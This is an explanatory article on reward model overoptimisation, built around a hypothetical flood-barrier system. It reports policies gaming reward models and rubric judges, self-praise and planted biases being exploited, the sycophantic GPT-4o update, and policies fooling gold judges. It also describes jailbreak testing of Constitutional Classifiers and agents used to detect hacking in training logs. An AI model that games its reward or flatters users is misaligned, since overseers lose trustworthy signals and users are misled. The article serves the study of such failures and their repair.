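Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

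They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which keeps the one of n answers with the highest reward. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions were erratic like this, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

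The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. If the starting policy's gold score is set to zero, the gold score is

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α gives the early gain and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

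The formulas show where to stop. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd. The paper gives α and β only in graphs, so this example uses invented values:

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
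|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 1.48 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the gold score here peaks at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would lower it to 1.16. In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar gain. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

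Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, but the peak gold score is very sensitive to β. In the example, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the models, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

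Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It gained less because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between reward and gold score was almost the same. They warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

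Random error in the reward can't explain the fall, because independent errors that follow a bell curve would only slow the gold score's rise. The researchers mainly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes the rule that the highest achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

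M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and if the values of answers are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answers. If those values also follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) better than a typical one. This limit applies to every method of fitting the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score for their smallest reward model, and a straight line only 57.1 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40 per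 cent.

The experiments used best-of-n and a related method that reweights existing answers, and didn't train any policies. The argument also makes the same unrealistic assumption as Marklund and colleagues' theorem, that values are independent. Still, the river city shouldn't expect ten times as many judgements to let it optimise ten times as hard.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It treats the change in the policy's own probabilities as a score. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the current one, the gap between plans A and B is

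λ × [ ln( π(A)/π₀(A) ) − ln( π(B)/π₀(B) ) ],

where λ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point. Suppose the policy started with a 20 per cent chance of proposing each plan and now proposes A 40 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. The gap is λ × 2 ln 2, or about 1.39λ. Training puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the judges' choices.

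Overoptimisation happens even when there is no reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. Instead of using a gold score, they had GPT-4 compare each summary with a human-written one. As they weakened the constraint keeping the model close to its starting policy, the win rate rose and then fell. The least constrained policies did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

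Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that can be restated with three flood plans, A, B and C. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities, one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether the policy splits its choices evenly between them or proposes C nearly every time. Training can therefore move the policy towards plans that no judge has seen, without any reward model giving those plans a high score.

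One remedy might be to have a judge model compare the policy's latest answers throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) did this for short stories. Its gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit readers' votes, and smaller judges were trained on the gold judge's choices. Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing were more accurate at every size than judges that only named a winner. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that only named a winner trained the better policy.

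In one pair of runs, where the judges and policies all had 4 billion parameters, the researchers rated the policies on a chess-style scale. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501, by which stage a policy trained by a judge with no special preparation had 542. The policy trained by the non-reasoning judge reached 961. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so this doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. The gold judge, like the non-reasoning judges, only named a winner, so it may have favored the same kinds of answers as they did. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive overall. Still, the city's audit could easily have picked the judge that trained the worse policy.

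### Satisfying the rubric

Policies trained on rubrics in 2026 followed the same rise and fall, even though rubrics look harder to exploit than a single overall mark because each criterion is specific. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using a cheap judge model for the reward. Every 20 steps they tested it on unfamiliar medical questions and had both the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company mark the answers. The stronger judge's marks peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's marks kept rising to 72 per cent. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's marks fell by 21.5 points from their peak.

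The stronger judge could be biased too, but a constant bias would only move its whole curve up or down, not make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues point to criteria that recur in many rubrics, such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion whatever the rest of the answer contains.

Anas Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the source of such undeserved marks in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the training judge's decisions to credit criteria it had not credited before. With a weak training judge, the share of those decisions that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward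 trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only some parts of the criterion. In 35 per cent, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was about the right topic but didn't make the required point. A model could exploit the first kind of mistake by writing a flood plan that warns residents but provides no transport, when the criterion asks for both.

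Using a better judge doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, only evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that saw only the answers preferred the original. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, the original model won on 78.4 per cent of prompts in the comparisons without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

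Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for how much they included. Adding a claim could earn a mark, and wrong claims seldom lost one. Their evidence is only a correlation. The city's storm rubric would have the same weakness if it gave marks for mentioning the ferry, the farms and the hospital but none for getting the water levels right.

### Planting a bias in the judge

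When a real judge's marks and true quality diverge, it is hard to tell which of the judge's many biases is responsible. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

They define reward hacking as training that raises the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. Nobody can observe the two terms separately in an ordinary judge, so they built one that kept them separate. One model marked each answer against the rubric, and another checked for a single planted feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was there. The first model's mark stood for true quality, although that model had its own biases.

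The planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each of them, once with instruction-following tasks and once with medical questions. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly inflated scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers:

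| Planted feature | Start of hacking, instruction-following | Start of hacking, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | none | step 68 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |
| Fixed format | step 301 | none |

How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers compared with bad ones early in training. In the first 60 steps, the particular words appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones, so learning to give better answers did not suppress them. The odds of finding self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. In the two runs without hacking, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover, as the exposure formula would also suggest.

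Once hacking began, the feature usually spread fast. Its frequency rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps in every case except the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring answers. That format was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model produced it 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

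The effect on quality could be severe. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The model that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1, lower than before training. But on a general test marked by another language model, some of the models that had learned to exploit the reward did as well as the untrained one or slightly better. Wang and colleagues think the marking model may also have given higher scores for these habits.

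### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Overoptimisation has also affected a publicly released model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and their weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new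 signal probably made the problem worse.

Changes that are harmless singly can together make a reward favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. All the weight starts on the main signal, and two changes each move 0.2 of it to approval. After either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but after both, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

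Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

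The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said the release was "the wrong call", added tests for sycophancy and promised to let doubts about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

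This account comes from the company responsible, and it doesn't isolate the effect of each change. In the river city, the counterpart to the thumbs-up signal would be residents rating the barrier system after each storm warning. A policy could then raise its reward by sending calmer messages, and residents might approve of them until a flood came.

### When there is no gold score

In the laboratory experiments, researchers could see the peak because they had a gold score. The peak does not appear in the training reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four runs, the training judge's marks were highest at or near the last checkpoint, even in runs where the stronger judges' marks peaked mid-training.

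The closest thing to a gold score for a reward based on harm and benefit is what eventually happens to people. The city would get that information only from real storms, and severe ones are rare. No one would be left to collect it after human extinction. Simulations can supply some of the missing evidence, but only about harms their builders thought to include.

A gold model can't give a definitive answer either, because it may be wrong about what people value. In a forum summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao notes that the experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Gao thinks this mismatch is plausibly most of the difficulty in giving an AI system the right objective. The curves therefore measure the loss from imitating the gold model imperfectly and exclude any further loss from the gold model's own errors.

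The city can still keep a stronger judge in reserve. A panel of engineers, doctors and residents from every district could review a small sample of each week's new plans, and their verdicts would never enter the reward. If the panel's marks started to fall while the reward rose, the city would know something had gone wrong without trusting the exact level of either score. But the reserve judge may have the same weaknesses as the training judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the gold judge, and won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

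Comparing early and late plans is another way to detect hacking. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent their training logs, including the inflated scores but not the true-quality marks, and asked it to find when hacking began. The best version detected hacking in all six cases, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, probably because a single answer containing a blessing looks harmless. However, each log contained only one planted bias, and a real judge has many.

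OpenAI discovered its mistake because millions of people could see the flattery, and it could restore the old model. A flood controller's faults may stay hidden until a rare storm, and the people harmed most may be unable to send feedback. The city would have to act on its testers' doubts before the system controlled real gates, even if the reward and the simulations looked good.

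## Repairing the score

When a policy exploits its reward model, engineers can go back to an earlier version or repair the score and train again. Most repairs make errors rarer or smaller, but each leaves some kinds of error untouched.

### Several reward models instead of one

A reward model may overrate a plan by chance, because of the random numbers that started its training or the order in which it read the data. A second model, trained separately, may not make the same mistake. Engineers can therefore train several models, called an *ensemble*, and lower the reward for plans on which they disagree. Suppose four models score two flood plans:

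| | Plan J | Plan K |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the four models | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 6.0 | 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.9 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.49 | 2.58 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 2.40 |

Plan J has the higher mean score, but only because the fourth model gives it 6.0. The three cautious rules select plan K. They would do the same even if the fourth model were the only one that had scored plan J correctly, so caution sometimes leads the city to reject a better plan.

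In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these ideas by repeating the OpenAI experiments with a gold model. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. When a system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall with either the minimum or the variance penalty. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single model, and up to about 75 per cent higher with flipped labels. The plain mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

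*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a larger study at Google, was less encouraging. It trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five separate rounds of pretraining (the initial training on ordinary text) and five random seeds for the later training on human judgements. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar cases, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were harder to exploit than those whose members shared their pretraining, as Coste's did, but they took far more computation to build.

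Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Policies trained on them wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused a few formats.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to give the models' scores a common zero, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't set one. If the third model subtracted 10 from every plan's score, its score would always be the minimum and the other three models would have no influence. A small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair prevents this by keeping the scores centred on zero.

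### Errors that every member shares

Now suppose plan L sends the water just beyond the edge of the map. All four models learned from judges who used that map, and they score the plan 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. Plan L beats J and K under every rule in the table.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such an error from the models' scores alone. Plan L could be worth 4, in which case the models are right, or worth nothing, in which case they all overrate it by 4. Their scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases.

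Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of adding models. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, they reduce the variance of the mean's error only as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. The paper also bounds how much the mean overstates the value of the best-scoring candidate. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors are light-tailed, the expected overstatement among K candidates is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant added to all the scores. For 1,000 candidates, a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for each model's error, the limit is 3.7 points with one model, 2.9 with four and 2.6 with any number.

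*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training on it leads to the policy that scores highest on the biased average.

Using models from different developers as evaluators may help, but it did not prevent exploitation in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). That paper trained a small language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when four evaluators, the model itself and three from other developers, judged its solutions correct. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward was a plain average of their judgments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more cautious rule for combining them would have worked.

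Detecting an error that all the models in an ensemble share requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A single stronger judge cannot reliably measure this error, because any random error in that judge's marks looks exactly like a shared one. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures, preferably of different kinds, whose errors are independent. For the barriers, these could be recorded water depths and the verdicts of a residents' panel.

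### Changing how the reward model learns

Hong and colleagues examined how unanimous choices produce ever larger score gaps inside the network. A reward model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and multiplies it by a set of output weights to get the reward. The overall size of the weights hardly changed during training, so the model widened the gaps largely by lengthening the vectors. Their lengths became increasingly uneven, which the researchers consider the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar cases.

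Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ × (average reward in the batch)²,

where a batch is the group of comparisons that the model processes together, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If a batch contains one pair with rewards of 3 and 1 and another with 9 and −1, the average is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. Rewards of 100 and −100 would incur no penalty at all, so the method doesn't limit gaps directly. In the experiments, though, it made the vectors' lengths more even.

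An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way gained more than 5 per cent on difficult comparisons. A policy trained on it wrote answers 40 per cent shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, rose by 7 per cent. The shorter answers suggest that the repaired score gave less credit for padding. But centring the scores is not always worthwhile. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty at several strengths and left it out of the model's standard training.

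Another approach is to penalise a reward model for giving different scores to an answer and a paraphrase of it. *reWordBench* (2025) found that this made the model more reliable when the inputs changed in other ways, and that policies optimised against it gave better answers. The improvement did not extend to the benchmark's safety questions, presumably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. A flood model trained to ignore wording in descriptions of river storms might therefore still give different scores to paraphrases of a plan for a chemical spill.

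Zhang and colleagues proposed combining comparisons with attribute scores, which also made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data. For the barriers, the attributes might be the depth of water in homes, the length of the warning and access to the hospital. Good training data for attributes are scarce, and the comparisons help make up for this. The method still does not protect against harm to something that is not on the list of attributes and that the judges did not notice.

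### Using a reward model to find its own errors

Engineers can look for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them, and add them to the training data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model itself to guide the search.

REFORM starts its search with a policy trained to give answers that people prefer. At each word, the policy considers only the most likely continuations and chooses one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent, which should produce a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers that score highly, REFORM runs the same search for high scores with a second policy, trained on people's choices with the labels reversed. It keeps an answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly, then trains a new reward model on the original data and the corrected rankings.

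Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5 per cent of the original pairs, those the model was most confident about. This enlarged the training data by about 10 per cent, while a rival method made it eight times as large. They then tested how much accuracy fell when answers contained padding, repetition, misspellings or capitalised words. REFORM improved robustness by an average of 35 to 45 per cent, although it did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the model made three more errors on the first and nine more on the second.

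In the flood example, a program trained on approved plans could adjust the gates in small, plausible steps that lowered the score, and a program trained on rejected plans could make similar adjustments that raised it. Both programs would have learned from the same judges as the reward model, so a harm that those judges overlooked would not show up as an error. REFORM also assumes that the first program's outputs stay good and the second's stay bad. The researchers didn't have people check the variants before using them, though they suggest that others could. They don't claim that the repaired model is robust to every change, because no search can generate every possible failure.

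### Repairing a rubric

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the decline in their medical and science policies with *Rubric Dropout*, which keeps changing what the policy is rewarded for. At each training step, they removed a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and graded all the answers to a question on the rest.

On average, dropout changes only the size of a plan's lead over its rivals, which the training method then rescales. But dropout also adds noise, most of all to plans that rely on a single criterion. Suppose one plan leads by 1 point on one criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second only 0.16. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

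With about half the criteria dropped, the science policy's marks from the stronger judge averaged 57.4 per cent late in training, compared with 50.4 without dropout. On medical questions the figures were 30.1 and 28.2. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Science marks still fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar either way, so a team that could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly all the figures come from single training runs.

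Criteria that repeat one another weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each one independently with a 50 per cent chance removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and this raised the stronger judge's marks by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

If the city dropped "nobody is in danger of drowning" from half its training steps, plans that drowned people would sometimes earn full marks. The paper suggests that designers could exempt such criteria from dropping, but doesn't test this.

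*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the rubric before training, whereas dropout leaves its wording unchanged. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the task, and a judge that can't see the rubric confirms the failure. A third model then revises the rubric, and further checks ensure that the bad answer now loses marks and the valid criteria are kept. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

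Given the storm rubric, the attacker might propose a plan that keeps people safe, the farms dry and the hospital open but floods the water treatment works. The repair would then add a criterion about drinking water.

Across nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09 per cent of the time, compared with 73.97 per cent for the best existing method and 70.11 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69 per cent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer rubrics don't explain the gain.

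Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. The evidence that they exploited their reward less is indirect. Their advantage remained after correcting for length and style, but the paper doesn't compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's over the course of training. The same underlying model also served as attacker, judge and repairer, so it would neither find nor confirm a fault that depends on information it lacks, such as the treatment works being on low ground.

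### Fresh judgements of the new policy

The most direct repair is to ask people about the plans the policy is making now. This helped with the endless rallies in Pong.

New judgements are valuable because training that exploits an error in the score makes the affected plans more common, and so easier to find by sampling. Suppose a harmful kind of plan makes up 0.05 per cent of the starting policy's output. A random sample of 200 plans has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Once training has raised the share to 2 per cent, the chance is about 98 per cent.

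The time needed to collect new judgements depends on how hard the plans are to judge. The *TASTE* experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal. At that rate, each expert would need 33 hours to judge 200 flood plans, and the city would have to repeat the exercise as the policy changed. To save time, the city could ask only about plans on which an ensemble disagrees, but this method did no better than random choice in an earlier study that Afrin and Shihab cite, and it would miss plan L altogether. New judgements also don't help with harms that people can't see, such as flooding beyond the map.

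Simulators need fresh data for the same reason, and a flood reward would depend on one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a simulator should minimise its worst error about any policy, not its average error. They look for the simulator that achieves

the minimum over simulators of [ the maximum over policies π of | V(π) − V̂(π) | ],

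where V(π) is the policy's value in the real world and V̂(π) is its value in the simulator. To find the worst policy, they train one whose reward is the simulator's error, then collect real data in the situations it reaches. In control tasks, this made predictions 1.5 to 2.2 times more accurate in the situations that mattered most. A city can't order a real flood to test its simulator, but it could try unusual gate settings in ordinary weather.

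### Harm classifiers under attack

Few learned models of harm have faced as much deliberate attack as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These models screen conversations with a chatbot and block dangerous help, mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on machine-written examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden content. Its testers looked for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting past the safeguards, and especially for universal ones that work on most forbidden questions. The company reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) and accompanying posts:

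| Test | Hours of attack | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | more than 3,000 | no universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | about 3,700 | four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Successor, January 2026 | about 1,700 | one serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version let through 4.4 per cent of machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 86 per cent for the unguarded chatbot. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 per cent. A later version refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and added about 1 per cent to the computation. Much of the saving comes from checking every conversation with a method that needs little computation,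 then passing only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

These results show that a learned judgement of harm can withstand thousands of hours of skilled attack, and that repairing it after each failure can make it stronger while using less compute to run. They are the best evidence that learned scores don't have to fail under pressure. However, several features of the task made it easier than scoring human benefit.

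The classifiers cover a few kinds of harm that experts can describe in advance. They only have to decide whether to block an answer, and testers can check whether a blocked answer would have been dangerous. A score for protecting people would have to rank every outcome, including cases like moving a district, where no expert could say which ranking was correct.

Refusing is also a fairly safe response for a chatbot. But a flood filter that wrongly blocked 0.05 per cent of hourly decisions would make that mistake about four times a year, and during a storm the system would still have to open the gates, close them or leave them as they are.

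Human attackers are inventive and know what they are trying to achieve, whereas most policies in these experiments repeated whatever scored well. But a policy in training gets a numerical score for every attempt, which makes small improvements easy to find, while an attacker facing a classifier usually learns only whether an attempt got through. Even the small training runs in *Rubric Armor* graded about 48,000 answers each.

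The classifiers therefore give more reason to hope for a filter against specific harms than for a general score of human benefit. The city could train a filter to detect a few harms that it can define, such as flooding an occupied home without warning. It could then attack the filter to find its weaknesses, and use it to reject plans that would cause those harms, however high their reward. The reward model would still have to rank the remaining plans, and the filter's performance would not be evidence that the reward model ranked them well.

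## Limiting how hard the score is pursued

Even after repairs, the river city's reward model will contain undiscovered errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that such errors are inevitable, because a learned reward has the same limitations as any other trained model and never fully captures what its developers intend. Some methods therefore leave the score imperfect and change how a policy uses it. Each method gives up some of the benefit a perfect score would bring, and someone has to decide how much to give up.

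### Keeping several views in the score

A score can go wrong by giving an ambiguous goal one exact meaning. In the forum post *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about population ethics. A hundred reasonable simulations each introduce the subject slightly differently. In 45, the person decides that total well-being matters, in 15 that average well-being does, and in 40 that some compromise is best.

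The simulations have already supplied everything there is to know about the person's possible opinions, so what remains is fuzziness, not uncertainty, and someone has to choose how to turn it into a score. Suppose the three views rate three possible futures as follows, on an invented scale from 0 to 1:

| Future population | Total (45) | Average (15) | Compromise (40) | Weighted sum | Soft minimum |
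|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Rounding to the most common view selects the vast population, although it is the worst of the three on both other views. The weighted sum selects the large one. A *soft minimum* selects the moderate one, because it marks a future down heavily for doing badly on any view. The table uses

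−(1/k) × ln( 0.45e^(−k·u₁) + 0.15e^(−k·u₂) + 0.40e^(−k·u₃) ),

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three ratings and k is 10. A larger k brings the result closer to the lowest rating, and a smaller k brings it closer to the weighted sum. With k at 2, the large population would win again, by 0.68 to 0.59. Whoever sets k therefore decides how much protection a minority view gets.

Armstrong considers all these options valid, since nobody has defined the correct way to resolve such a case. Designers could use a soft minimum to protect against Goodhart's law even if they don't believe the ambiguity is real.

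People's labels can't settle every choice of this kind. Armstrong mentions a photo of a cat that he and his colleagues consistently mistook for a dog, and an imaginary photo of a kidnapped friend with a sign saying the kidnappers will free the friend if the viewer labels the image "dog". A good dog classifier would have to depart from the human label in both cases, and the designers have to decide what would justify that.

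### Allowing for values that nobody has listed

A second post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, applies the soft minimum's logic to values that are missing from the score. In its example, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Returns diminish, so spending 200 on a variable raises it from zero to about 14, the square root of 200.

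With square-root returns throughout, the agent's behaviour depends on what it maximises:

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each other variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

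The first agent protects only the five variables it knows about and sacrifices everything else. The second does better just by taking into account that people value other things too. The third protects all the variables equally, but this lowers the average by 14 per cent and loses most of the gains on the five known variables.

Armstrong also makes some variables "stiff", so that they need 40 times as many resources to reach the same value. An agent that maximises the average nearly abandons them. With 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one, so an agent that maximises the expected minimum has to raise all 1,005 variables together. Each then reaches only about 0.62, and less as more variables become stiff.

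Someone still has to list the 1,000 candidates, which is hard when the danger comes from things nobody has thought of. The model also assumes that more of a variable is never bad. In the comments, Armstrong agrees that the model doesn't cover people who exploit the agent or values that change over time.

### Objections to mixing scores

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski questions the whole approach. Each candidate score is somewhat wrong, so a weighted sum of them is also somewhat wrong, and strong optimisation should eventually break it too.

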